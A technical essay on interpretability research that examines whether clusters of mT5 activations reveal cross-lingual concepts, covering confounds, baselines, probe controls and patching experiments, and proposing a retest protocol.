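Very frequent words could affect CALIGN, which ignores clusters with five types or fewer. If the sample doesn't limit how often a word occurs, a word with thousands of occurrences could fill a layer-0 cluster by itself, because a centroid placed exactly on it removes the error for all of them at once. At layer 12, the same word might share its clusters with others. CALIGN would then ignore many more clusters at layer 0 than at layer 12. For example, if 100 of 600 clusters are aligned and another 100 are ignored, the score is 16.7% when the ignored clusters count in the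 total and 20% when they don't. Nobody has tested whether this matters in mT5, but publishing the number of ignored clusters at each layer would show whether it does.

Tiny clusters also match word categories more easily, as with the cluster of "good" and "great". If a category covers 30% of the vocabulary, two random words will both belong to it 9% of the time, but at least nine out of ten random words will belong to it only about once in 7,000 tries. A change in cluster size across layers could therefore be mistaken for a change in the kinds of words that cluster together.

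### Dimensions that dominate the distances

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions can determine nearly all of the measured similarity between activations. They calculated the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, then removed the dimension that contributed most and calculated the similarities again. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explain.

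| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.9% | 4.6% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| GPT-2 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 81.9% |
| XLNet | 99.9% | 12.4% | 2.8% |

At layer 11 of BERT, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Results were much the same with Euclidean distance. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these dimensions to zero hardly changed the models' predictions, so the distances mostly reflected dimensions the models barely used.

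K-means can have the same problem, because each dimension contributes to W in proportion to its variance. Suppose 767 dimensions each have a variance of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 50. That last dimension accounts for 2,500 of the total variance of 3,267, or 77%, so K-means would split the data mostly along it.

The usual remedy is standardisation. For each dimension, researchers subtract the mean μ and divide by the standard deviation σ:

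z = (x − μ) / σ

After standardisation, the later layers agreed with human judgements of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, or better. The decline in general word meaning that Vulić and colleagues found in BERT's upper layers may therefore come partly from the distance measure. But standardisation gives a dimension of pure noise the same weight as an informative one, so it makes sense to cluster both the standardised and the original vectors.

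Timkey and van Schijndel did not test mT5, and it is unknown whether the model has such dimensions in the layers that matter here. Even if it does, they might not hide alignment. For example, a dimension that marks the start of a sentence could group "And", "So", "But", "Now", "Then" and "Because" in English, and "Und", "Also", "Aber", "Jetzt", "Dann" and "Weil" in German. The two clusters would align because speakers of both languages start sentences with such words.

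The encoder's final normalisation is another possible cause. After the last block, it rescales each activation and multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. If the layer-12 activations were saved after this step, their dimensions have different relative scales from those at layer 9. Changing the scales was enough to change the best grouping in the four-word example with "quickly" and "warmly". This step could explain some of the difference between layers 9 and 12, but not a rise that starts in lower layers.

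### Matches that need no translation

A dictionary made from translated talks contains many words that are the same in both languages, such as "Obama" and "2010". A cluster of names can therefore align even if a model has learned nothing about how the two languages correspond.

Such words can change the result of a comparison. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) found that a quarter of the entries in a large set of bilingual test dictionaries were proper nouns. Removing these names widened the gap between the two best translation systems from 3.4% to 17.2%. The dictionaries also lacked many correct translations, which had inflated the gap between the two systems on English to Bulgarian from 0.1% to 6.7%.

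Names could explain a rise in alignment only if they clustered together more in deeper layers. There is some evidence for this from BERT-type models, where clusters of capitalised words became more common in the higher layers and nearly all of these clusters consisted of named entities. This is untested in mT5. Removing identical strings would test it for German, French and Spanish, but not for Arabic, which spells names in its own script. Mousi and colleagues show a cluster that mixes Arabic and English names, so a fair test would also have to remove words that a name tagger recognises.

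The parallel text could also create matches. Attention adds information from the sentence to each word's representation, so "boat", "fish" and "deep" may move closer together if they come from the same talk about the sea. The German sample contains the same talk, so "Boot", "Fisch" and "tief" may group there as well. The clusters would then align because the two samples contain the same sentences in different languages. This effect could grow with depth, as each block mixes in more context, and even random attention weights might produce some of it. Taking the English words from one half of the talks and the German words from the other half would remove the effect.

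### Why a shuffled baseline is too easy to beat

A simple check for luck is to shuffle the German words among the German clusters and calculate CALIGN again. The result can be worked out in advance. Suppose each language has 600 clusters of 20 word types, or 12,000 types in all, and every English word has ten translations among the German ones. The chance that a random German cluster contains at least one of them is about

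p = (10 × 20) / 12,000 = 1/60

To align, an English cluster needs matches for 16 of its 20 words. There are 4,845 ways to choose 16 words out of 20, so if the words match independently, the probability is about

4,845 × (1/60)¹⁶ × (59/60)⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵

Cluster size cancels out of p, which is the number of translations divided by K. The table also includes the loosest settings Mousi and colleagues tried and the smallest clusters they allowed. With 600 clusters in each language, there are 360,000 cluster pairs.

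| Types per cluster | Translations per word | Matches needed | Probability for one pair | Expected number among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 |

Several synonyms can match the same translation, so real words are not independent, and chance matches are more common than in the table. Even so, a shuffled CALIGN would be close to zero at every layer, and subtracting it would barely change the scores. Neither the 20% in mT5's encoder nor a much lower score at layer 0 is due to chance. The shuffle that Mathewson used for NLLB-200 has the same limitation. For COLAP, by contrast, shuffling gives a score near 100%.

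A useful baseline has to keep the other possible explanations and remove only the one under test.

| Baseline | What could still produce alignment |
|---|---|
| mT5 with all weights random | Shared spelling, tokenization and parallel sentences |
| mT5 with its trained embedding table and random blocks | The same, plus translations that lie close together in the vocabulary |
| Static word vectors trained on each language separately | Similar patterns of word use in the two languages |
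| Trained mT5 without names or identical strings | Anything except words that stay the same |

The static vectors may be the hardest baseline to beat. They give each word one vector based on the words around it, and colour words occur in similar contexts in most languages. If the static vectors also reached 20%, mT5's alignment would show only that it groups words about as well as a much simpler method.

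### What untrained networks have shown

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper similarly reports that a simple probe on the activations of an untrained BERT with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

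In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in the same way. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to identify the tokens that activated it. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell close to chance. Consistent token vectors were therefore enough to produce features that looked meaningful.

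A second measure did separate the networks. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the feature's entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy H is zero for a feature that is active on only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where features responded to one or a few tokens even in the last layers.

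For mT5, this suggests that a plausible cluster label is weak evidence of learning, and that a change in the clusters with depth is better evidence. But an mT5 with random weights could also show some change, because its attention would mix other words into each vector and shrink the contribution of a shared ending such as "ly" from block to block. Suffix clusters might then fade with depth without any training. A random network seems less likely to group Arabic and English words by topic, except through the parallel sentences.

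### Control tasks for probes

Probes need controls for a different reason, because they are themselves trained. A powerful probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving each word a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

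selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before BERT.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores slightly higher than layer 2 on accuracy for parts of speech, but layer 2 scores clearly higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from layer 1, which helps a probe on any task where a word usually has the same label. The same could be true of mT5's lower layers, so control tasks would make Dang and colleagues' curves for grammatical form easier to interpret.

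Selectivity can mislead, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the standard check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe and got 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is all the random task requires, so a high score on that task is not necessarily due to the probe.

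A better control preserves the suspected shortcut but removes any other link between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the text help more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Their probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

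The equivalent for CALIGN is to swap words only with others in the same grammatical form. If one German cluster holds nearly all the superlatives in the sample, swapping superlatives leaves it almost unchanged, and it still aligns with its English counterpart. In a cluster of colours, the swap would replace the colours with words drawn from thousands of other adjectives. The drop in CALIGN would then measure how much of the alignment depends on meaning beyond grammar.

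### A shuffled score that does matter

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) use a different clustering method on newer, decoder-only models. They first compress the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They then use HDBSCAN to find dense regions. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and can leave tokens out, whereas k-means assigns every token to a cluster. Tokens can belong to a cluster to different degrees.

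To measure how far languages share concepts, they clustered English and Mandarin text together. They then took 5,000 translated sentence pairs and calculated how each sentence's activity was distributed over the clusters. If p(c) and q(c) are the shares of cluster c in the English and the Mandarin sentence, their overlap is

shared mass = Σ_c min(p(c), q(c))

In the larger models, this score peaked at certain layers, and the peaks did not seem to reflect shared meaning. Some concepts were active on almost every sentence, so any two sentences overlapped. Specht and colleagues therefore shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times at each layer and subtracted the average shuffled score.

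| Model | Translated pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Most of the raw score is unrelated to translation. The largest Qwen model has the highest raw score, but the smallest has the largest difference between its raw and shuffled scores. Shuffling is more informative for this score than for CALIGN, because this score is graded and unrelated sentences overlap a lot, whereas CALIGN's strict threshold puts its chance level near zero.

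The study also had a language model label the English concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as semantic, syntactic or mixed, without telling it which layer they came from. Syntactic concepts, which covered grammar, word form and punctuation, kept a fairly high share through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's, then gave way to mixed ones. So the decline in form-based concepts does not depend on k-means, though purely semantic concepts did not replace them. The proportion of tokens that belonged to any concept also fell, from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones, so the later labels describe less of the text.

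The results on shared concepts fit the mT5 account less well. In the multilingual models, the difference between translated and shuffled pairs peaked in the first quarter of the layers. Concepts labelled semantic contributed to that peak, but much of the difference came from unlabelled concepts. These models have no encoder, so the results don't establish what happens in mT5's encoder.

### A protocol for retesting the claim in mT5

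The following test would use mT5-base and the same five languages.

1. Split the TED talks into two halves. Take the English words from one half and the other language's words from the other, and repeat the analysis with parallel text for comparison. Keep at most ten occurrences of each word, and use the same occurrences at every layer.
2. Save the activations at all 13 encoder levels, from layer 0 to layer 12, with the last one both before and after the final normalisation. Do the same for the decoder, and record what text it receives.
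3. Cluster the original and the standardised vectors. Run k-means from ten starting points at K = 600, 1,000 and 1,400, and run HDBSCAN as a method that doesn't share its assumptions.
4. For every cluster, record the number of word types, the entropy over types, the most common letter string and the most common grammatical form. Report how many clusters the minimum size excludes at each layer.
5. Ask annotators and a language model two separate questions about each cluster, one about shared form and one about shared meaning. Hide the layer, and mix in random lists of words as a control. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend testing a description on unseen examples, including near misses. A label such as "colours" should accept "turquoise" and reject "shiny".
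6. Calculate CALIGN in both directions, with and without names, numbers and identical strings. Repeat it after swapping words within the same grammatical form.
7. Run steps 2 to 6 on static word vectors, where there is only one layer, on 20 copies of mT5 with random weights, and on 20 copies with the trained embedding table and random blocks. Randomly rotating the activations, a cheap control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests for other methods, would be no use for k-means, because rotation leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged.
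8. Compare the change from layer 0 to layer 12 in the trained model with the change in each random copy. If b of the B copies change at least as much, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1). With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual limit of 0.05.

Researchers should set the criteria before they look at the results. The claim would pass if clusters based on form became rarer across the layers and clusters based on meaning became more common, both by more than in any random copy, and if Arabic–English alignment still rose after names and parallel sentences were removed. It would fail if the random copies showed the same trends, or if standardising the vectors removed them. If only the decline in form-based clusters remained, the part of the claim about lower layers would still hold, but the rise in alignment would need another explanation, such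 as grammar or names.

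## Does a model use the concepts that clustering finds?

Models probably use some of these concepts, but clustering alone can't show which. A cluster of colour words at layer 12 of mT5 shows only that the model places those words close together. To find out whether that closeness affects the output, researchers have to alter the activations and see what the model then produces. Several groups have done this in other models, and one has done it in a larger version of mT5, though with facts instead of clusters.

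Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, also regard earlier analyses of similarity between activations, including the mT5 study by Mousi and colleagues, as valuable but not causal.

### Present but unused

The four-word example with "quickly" at (4, 1), "warmly" at (4, 0), "quick" at (0, 1) and "warm" at (0, 0) shows how a concept can be present without being used. Suppose the next step of the model computes a score from each vector:

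score = 0 · x₁ + 1 · x₂

K-means with two clusters groups the words by suffix, which the first coordinate encodes. But the suffix has no effect on the output, since setting every first coordinate to zero leaves all four scores unchanged.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studies what determines Gemma 3's output language. In the model's later layers, a few sparse autoencoder features clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the activation at the position where those features were found did not change the output language. The model might still use the same information at another position.

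### Removing a concept

A removal test has three steps. Researchers find a direction c that represents the concept, such as a cluster's centroid. They then remove that direction from an activation x by projection:

x′ = x − ((x · c) / ‖c‖²) c

Finally, they measure how much the result changes. If c is (4, 0), the pure suffix direction, "quickly" moves from (4, 1) to (0, 1) and keeps its meaning. If c is (4, 0.5), the centroid of the suffix cluster, "quickly" moves to about (−0.06, 0.49) and also loses about half of its meaning coordinate. A centroid averages everything in its members' vectors, so removing it can remove more than the labeled concept.

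In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler version of this test with LACOAT, a method that explains single predictions through clusters. They clustered the activations of training words in models, most of which they had fine-tuned for the task. For a new sentence, LACOAT uses gradients to score how much each token contributed to the prediction, and keeps the tokens that account for half of the total. A small classifier assigns each of these tokens to a cluster, and ChatGPT describes what the cluster and the sentence have in common.

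For one negative film review, the cluster at layer 0 contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6 it contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it contained whole sentences related to the review. So the explanation became more specific to the task in deeper layers.

To test whether RoBERTa used these clusters, they subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster from the final activation of the classification token. RoBERTa bases its answer on this activation. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

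| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

They suspect that the effect was small in the third task because the relevant information is spread over several concepts.

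The first two results show large effects on the model's own predictions, but the random vectors are a weak control. In the sentiment task, the most important token at the last layer is usually the classification token, so the researchers subtracted the average of many similar activations from it. That could leave a vector near zero, and the classifier might give the same answer for all such vectors. If the two labels are equally common, a constant answer would change about half of the predictions, which is close to the reported result. Subtracting the average of another cluster with the same label would show how much of the effect depends on the particular concept.

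### A probe is not the model

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) introduces CLVQ-VAE, a cross-layer codebook method. For BERT and RoBERTa, the method assigns each layer-8 activation one of 400 codes and trains a small network to predict the layer-12 activations from these codes. The network also receives the original layer-8 activations, so the codes don't have to carry every detail.

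In the removal test, the researchers found the code of the most important token and projected it out of the sentence's representation at layer 8. They then gave the result to a probe trained on unaltered representations. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the largest drop in accuracy was from 87.8% to 5.9%, a relative drop of 93.2%. The smallest drop was 1.6%.

As well as removing random directions, the researchers removed codes that belonged to other tokens, which is a better control. Removing a random direction in a 768-dimensional space takes away only about 1/768 of a vector's squared length on average, so it barely changes the vector.

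| Model and task | Unaltered | Without the token's code | Without another code | Without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, news topics | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

The token's own code mattered more than other codes in eight of the nine combinations tested this way, all except Qwen on news topics. Removing other codes also caused large drops in some cases, so part of the effect comes from removing any direction the codebook has learned.

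The 5.9% accuracy is odd for a task with two labels, because a probe with no information about sentiment would still be right about half the time. The projection must have moved most of the reviews to the wrong side of the probe's boundary instead of erasing their sentiment.

The cross-layer design also explains little of the drop in that case, since a codebook trained on layer 8 alone produced a drop of 92.8%, compared with 28.6% for cluster centroids. Across all 12 combinations, CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five and clustering in three.

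A drop in a probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than a change in the model's own output, because the probe is a separate network. The drop shows that the probe relied on the direction, but RoBERTa may rely on other directions or other tokens, and its last four blocks never processed the altered vector. The researchers did not retrain the probe after the removal, so a retrained probe might still have read the label. For Llama and Qwen, they represented each sentence by the average of its token activations, an average those models don't use to make predictions.

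The study also tested whether people could interpret the concepts. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, without seeing the sentences, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's answer 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. The 266 judgements of each method cover only 19 sentences, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

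This result shows that people can infer the model's answer from the word clouds, but a concept can indicate the answer without causing it. When "entertainment" occurred in a negative review, it got a code whose tokens came from negative reviews 91% of the time. In a positive review, it got a different code, whose tokens came from positive reviews 97% of the time. People could recover the label from such codes even if the model didn't use them.

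### Swapping a concept between languages

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a concept, because the model's remaining layers process the altered activation. Dumas and colleagues used it to test whether Llama 2 has concepts that do not depend on language. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a word to translate. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

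| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

At this position, the output language is therefore settled before the concept, and the language can change while the concept stays the same.

To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. They also averaged the activation for "book" over several language pairs. The model produced "book" in Chinese when the patch began at any layer up to 15, and averaging over languages improved its translations. The finding held in six other decoder-only models. It fits the idea that an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as in Mathewson's analysis of NLLB-200, because averaging would leave the concept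 part intact. If each language stored "book" in its own way, the average would be a mixture that the model could not easily use.

*When Meanings Meet* applied the method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a decoder-only model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one example, the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. The researchers inserted the average activation for "mill" from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian prompts, and the model wrote "moulin", French for "mill". The researchers chose 256 pairs of nouns so that the two concepts in each pair shared no word in any of the languages.

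For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word without a patch. This was already true early in training, which is the main evidence that shared concepts emerge early. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 1% of training.

Some languages connect to the shared concepts better than others. Patching improved translation into English most, into Chinese less, and into Russian least, the same order as their shares of the training data. Rare words benefited less than common ones.

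Some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity and avoiding copied words rather than from better translation. For the French word "avocat", patching changed the output from "avocado" to "attorney", the expected answer. Both are correct translations, but averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists only in French. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French word "tour" into English instead of translating it as "tower".

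Native speakers sorted the model's outputs and found that they were more often partly right than completely wrong. A relatively common mistake was to give another word from the same category, such as "dress" for "skirt". This would make sense if the inserted activation lay in a semantic cluster with those of other clothing words, but the study did not compare the mistakes with clusters.

A patch can succeed without transferring a concept. Qian and Scherrer took activations from Gemma 3's good translations and patched them into its bad translations of the same sentences. At layer 16, activations from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as those from the matching sentence. Activations from the matching sentence worked better only from layer 17 on. On a four-choice reading test, patching from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and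 71% at layer 17, while patching from other questions left accuracy near chance.

The "mill" experiment is less open to this objection, because an activation from an unrelated word would not be expected to produce "moulin". But it tests whether one meaning is shared across languages, while a cluster contains many related meanings. Its success therefore does not show that the model uses what "mill" and "factory" have in common.

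### Tracing features through the layers

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it at once. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation into smaller parts. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that approximates the output of a model's feed-forward networks using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is computed from the activation at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. With these features, researchers can estimate how strongly each one influences later features and the next word.

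One study trained models similar to GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model. To measure how multilingual a feature is, the study calculated the entropy of its activity over the five languages, which is higher when the feature responds to them more evenly. Entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. A model trained without English showed the same pattern. A four-layer model did not, so the pattern may require more layers.

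Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the late-layer features for one language and added those for another, which made words in the new language much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. The model therefore uses these language features, but they do not determine the output alone. This intervention does not test the shared features in the middle layers, where semantic clusters would be expected.

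Llama, Gemma, EuroLLM and these small models have no encoder, and all their layers serve to predict the next word. We therefore can't infer the layer at which a concept becomes usable in mT5's encoder from the layer at which it becomes usable in these models.

### What is known about encoder-decoders

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied mT5-XL, among other models. They gave it statements such as "The capital of France is ___" and added random noise to the embeddings of "France". They then restored the original feed-forward outputs, a few layers at a time. Restorations throughout the encoder helped to recover the answer when made at the last token of the country's name. Lower and upper encoder layers therefore both affect the output, though the test doesn't show whether they contribute form or meaning.

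In another experiment, the researchers copied a decoder activation from an English statement, such as "France's capital is", into a statement in another language, such as the Spanish for "Germany's capital is". The model often answered with the capital of Germany, in English. The language came from the copied activation, and the country came from the encoder's Spanish input. This is good evidence that mT5's decoder can use the encoder's representation of a Spanish word while writing English.

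In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) let the decoder read an intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one. They tested a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 on an English sentence about a man named Siminoff who appeared on the shopping channel QVC. From layer 1, the French output was fluent but almost unrelated to the sentence. From layer 5, the output described Siminoff appearing on the television channel QVC, and from layer 7 it also included the word "shopping". For French, Italian and Dutch, translation quality rose quickly about halfway up the encoder.

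The decoder may produce bad output from a low encoder layer even if that layer contains the meaning. The decoder was trained on the top layer's output, and lower layers may represent the same information differently. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift.

A patching experiment could avoid the problem by returning each activation to the layer it came from. It would be easiest to start with NLLB-200, which can already translate:

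1. Record the encoder activation for "blue" at every layer in German, Spanish and Arabic sentences, and average it over the three languages. Use words that the tokenizer does not split.
2. Run an English sentence such as "She wore a red coat" with French as the output language. At one layer, replace the activation of "red" with the average for "blue", then let the remaining encoder blocks and the decoder run normally.
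3. Count how often "bleu" replaces "rouge" while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Repeat this for every layer and for many pairs of words.
4. For comparison, insert the activation of the English word "blue" from another sentence. Also insert an unrelated adjective, which should not produce "bleu".

If lower layers depend more on language-specific form, the average activation from other languages should work much worse there than the English activation, and the gap should shrink with depth. Both patches may fail near the top if the activation for "coat" already contains information about the coat's colour, so the gap between their success rates is more informative than either rate alone.

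Testing the cluster itself requires a different patch, such as replacing the vector for "red" with the centroid of the whole colour cluster. If the translation then usually contains some colour, the decoder uses what the colours have in common. In a lower layer, researchers could replace the vector for "quickly" with the centroid of the "-ly" cluster. A translation with some other adverb would suggest that the cluster encodes grammar as well as spelling.

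Base mT5 can't translate, but it can fill gaps in text. In the Spanish sentence "La capital de Francia es ___", researchers could replace the encoder activation for "Francia" with the average activation for "Germany" in other languages. If the answer changed from "París" to "Berlín", with the Spanish accent, the replacement would have changed the concept but not the language.
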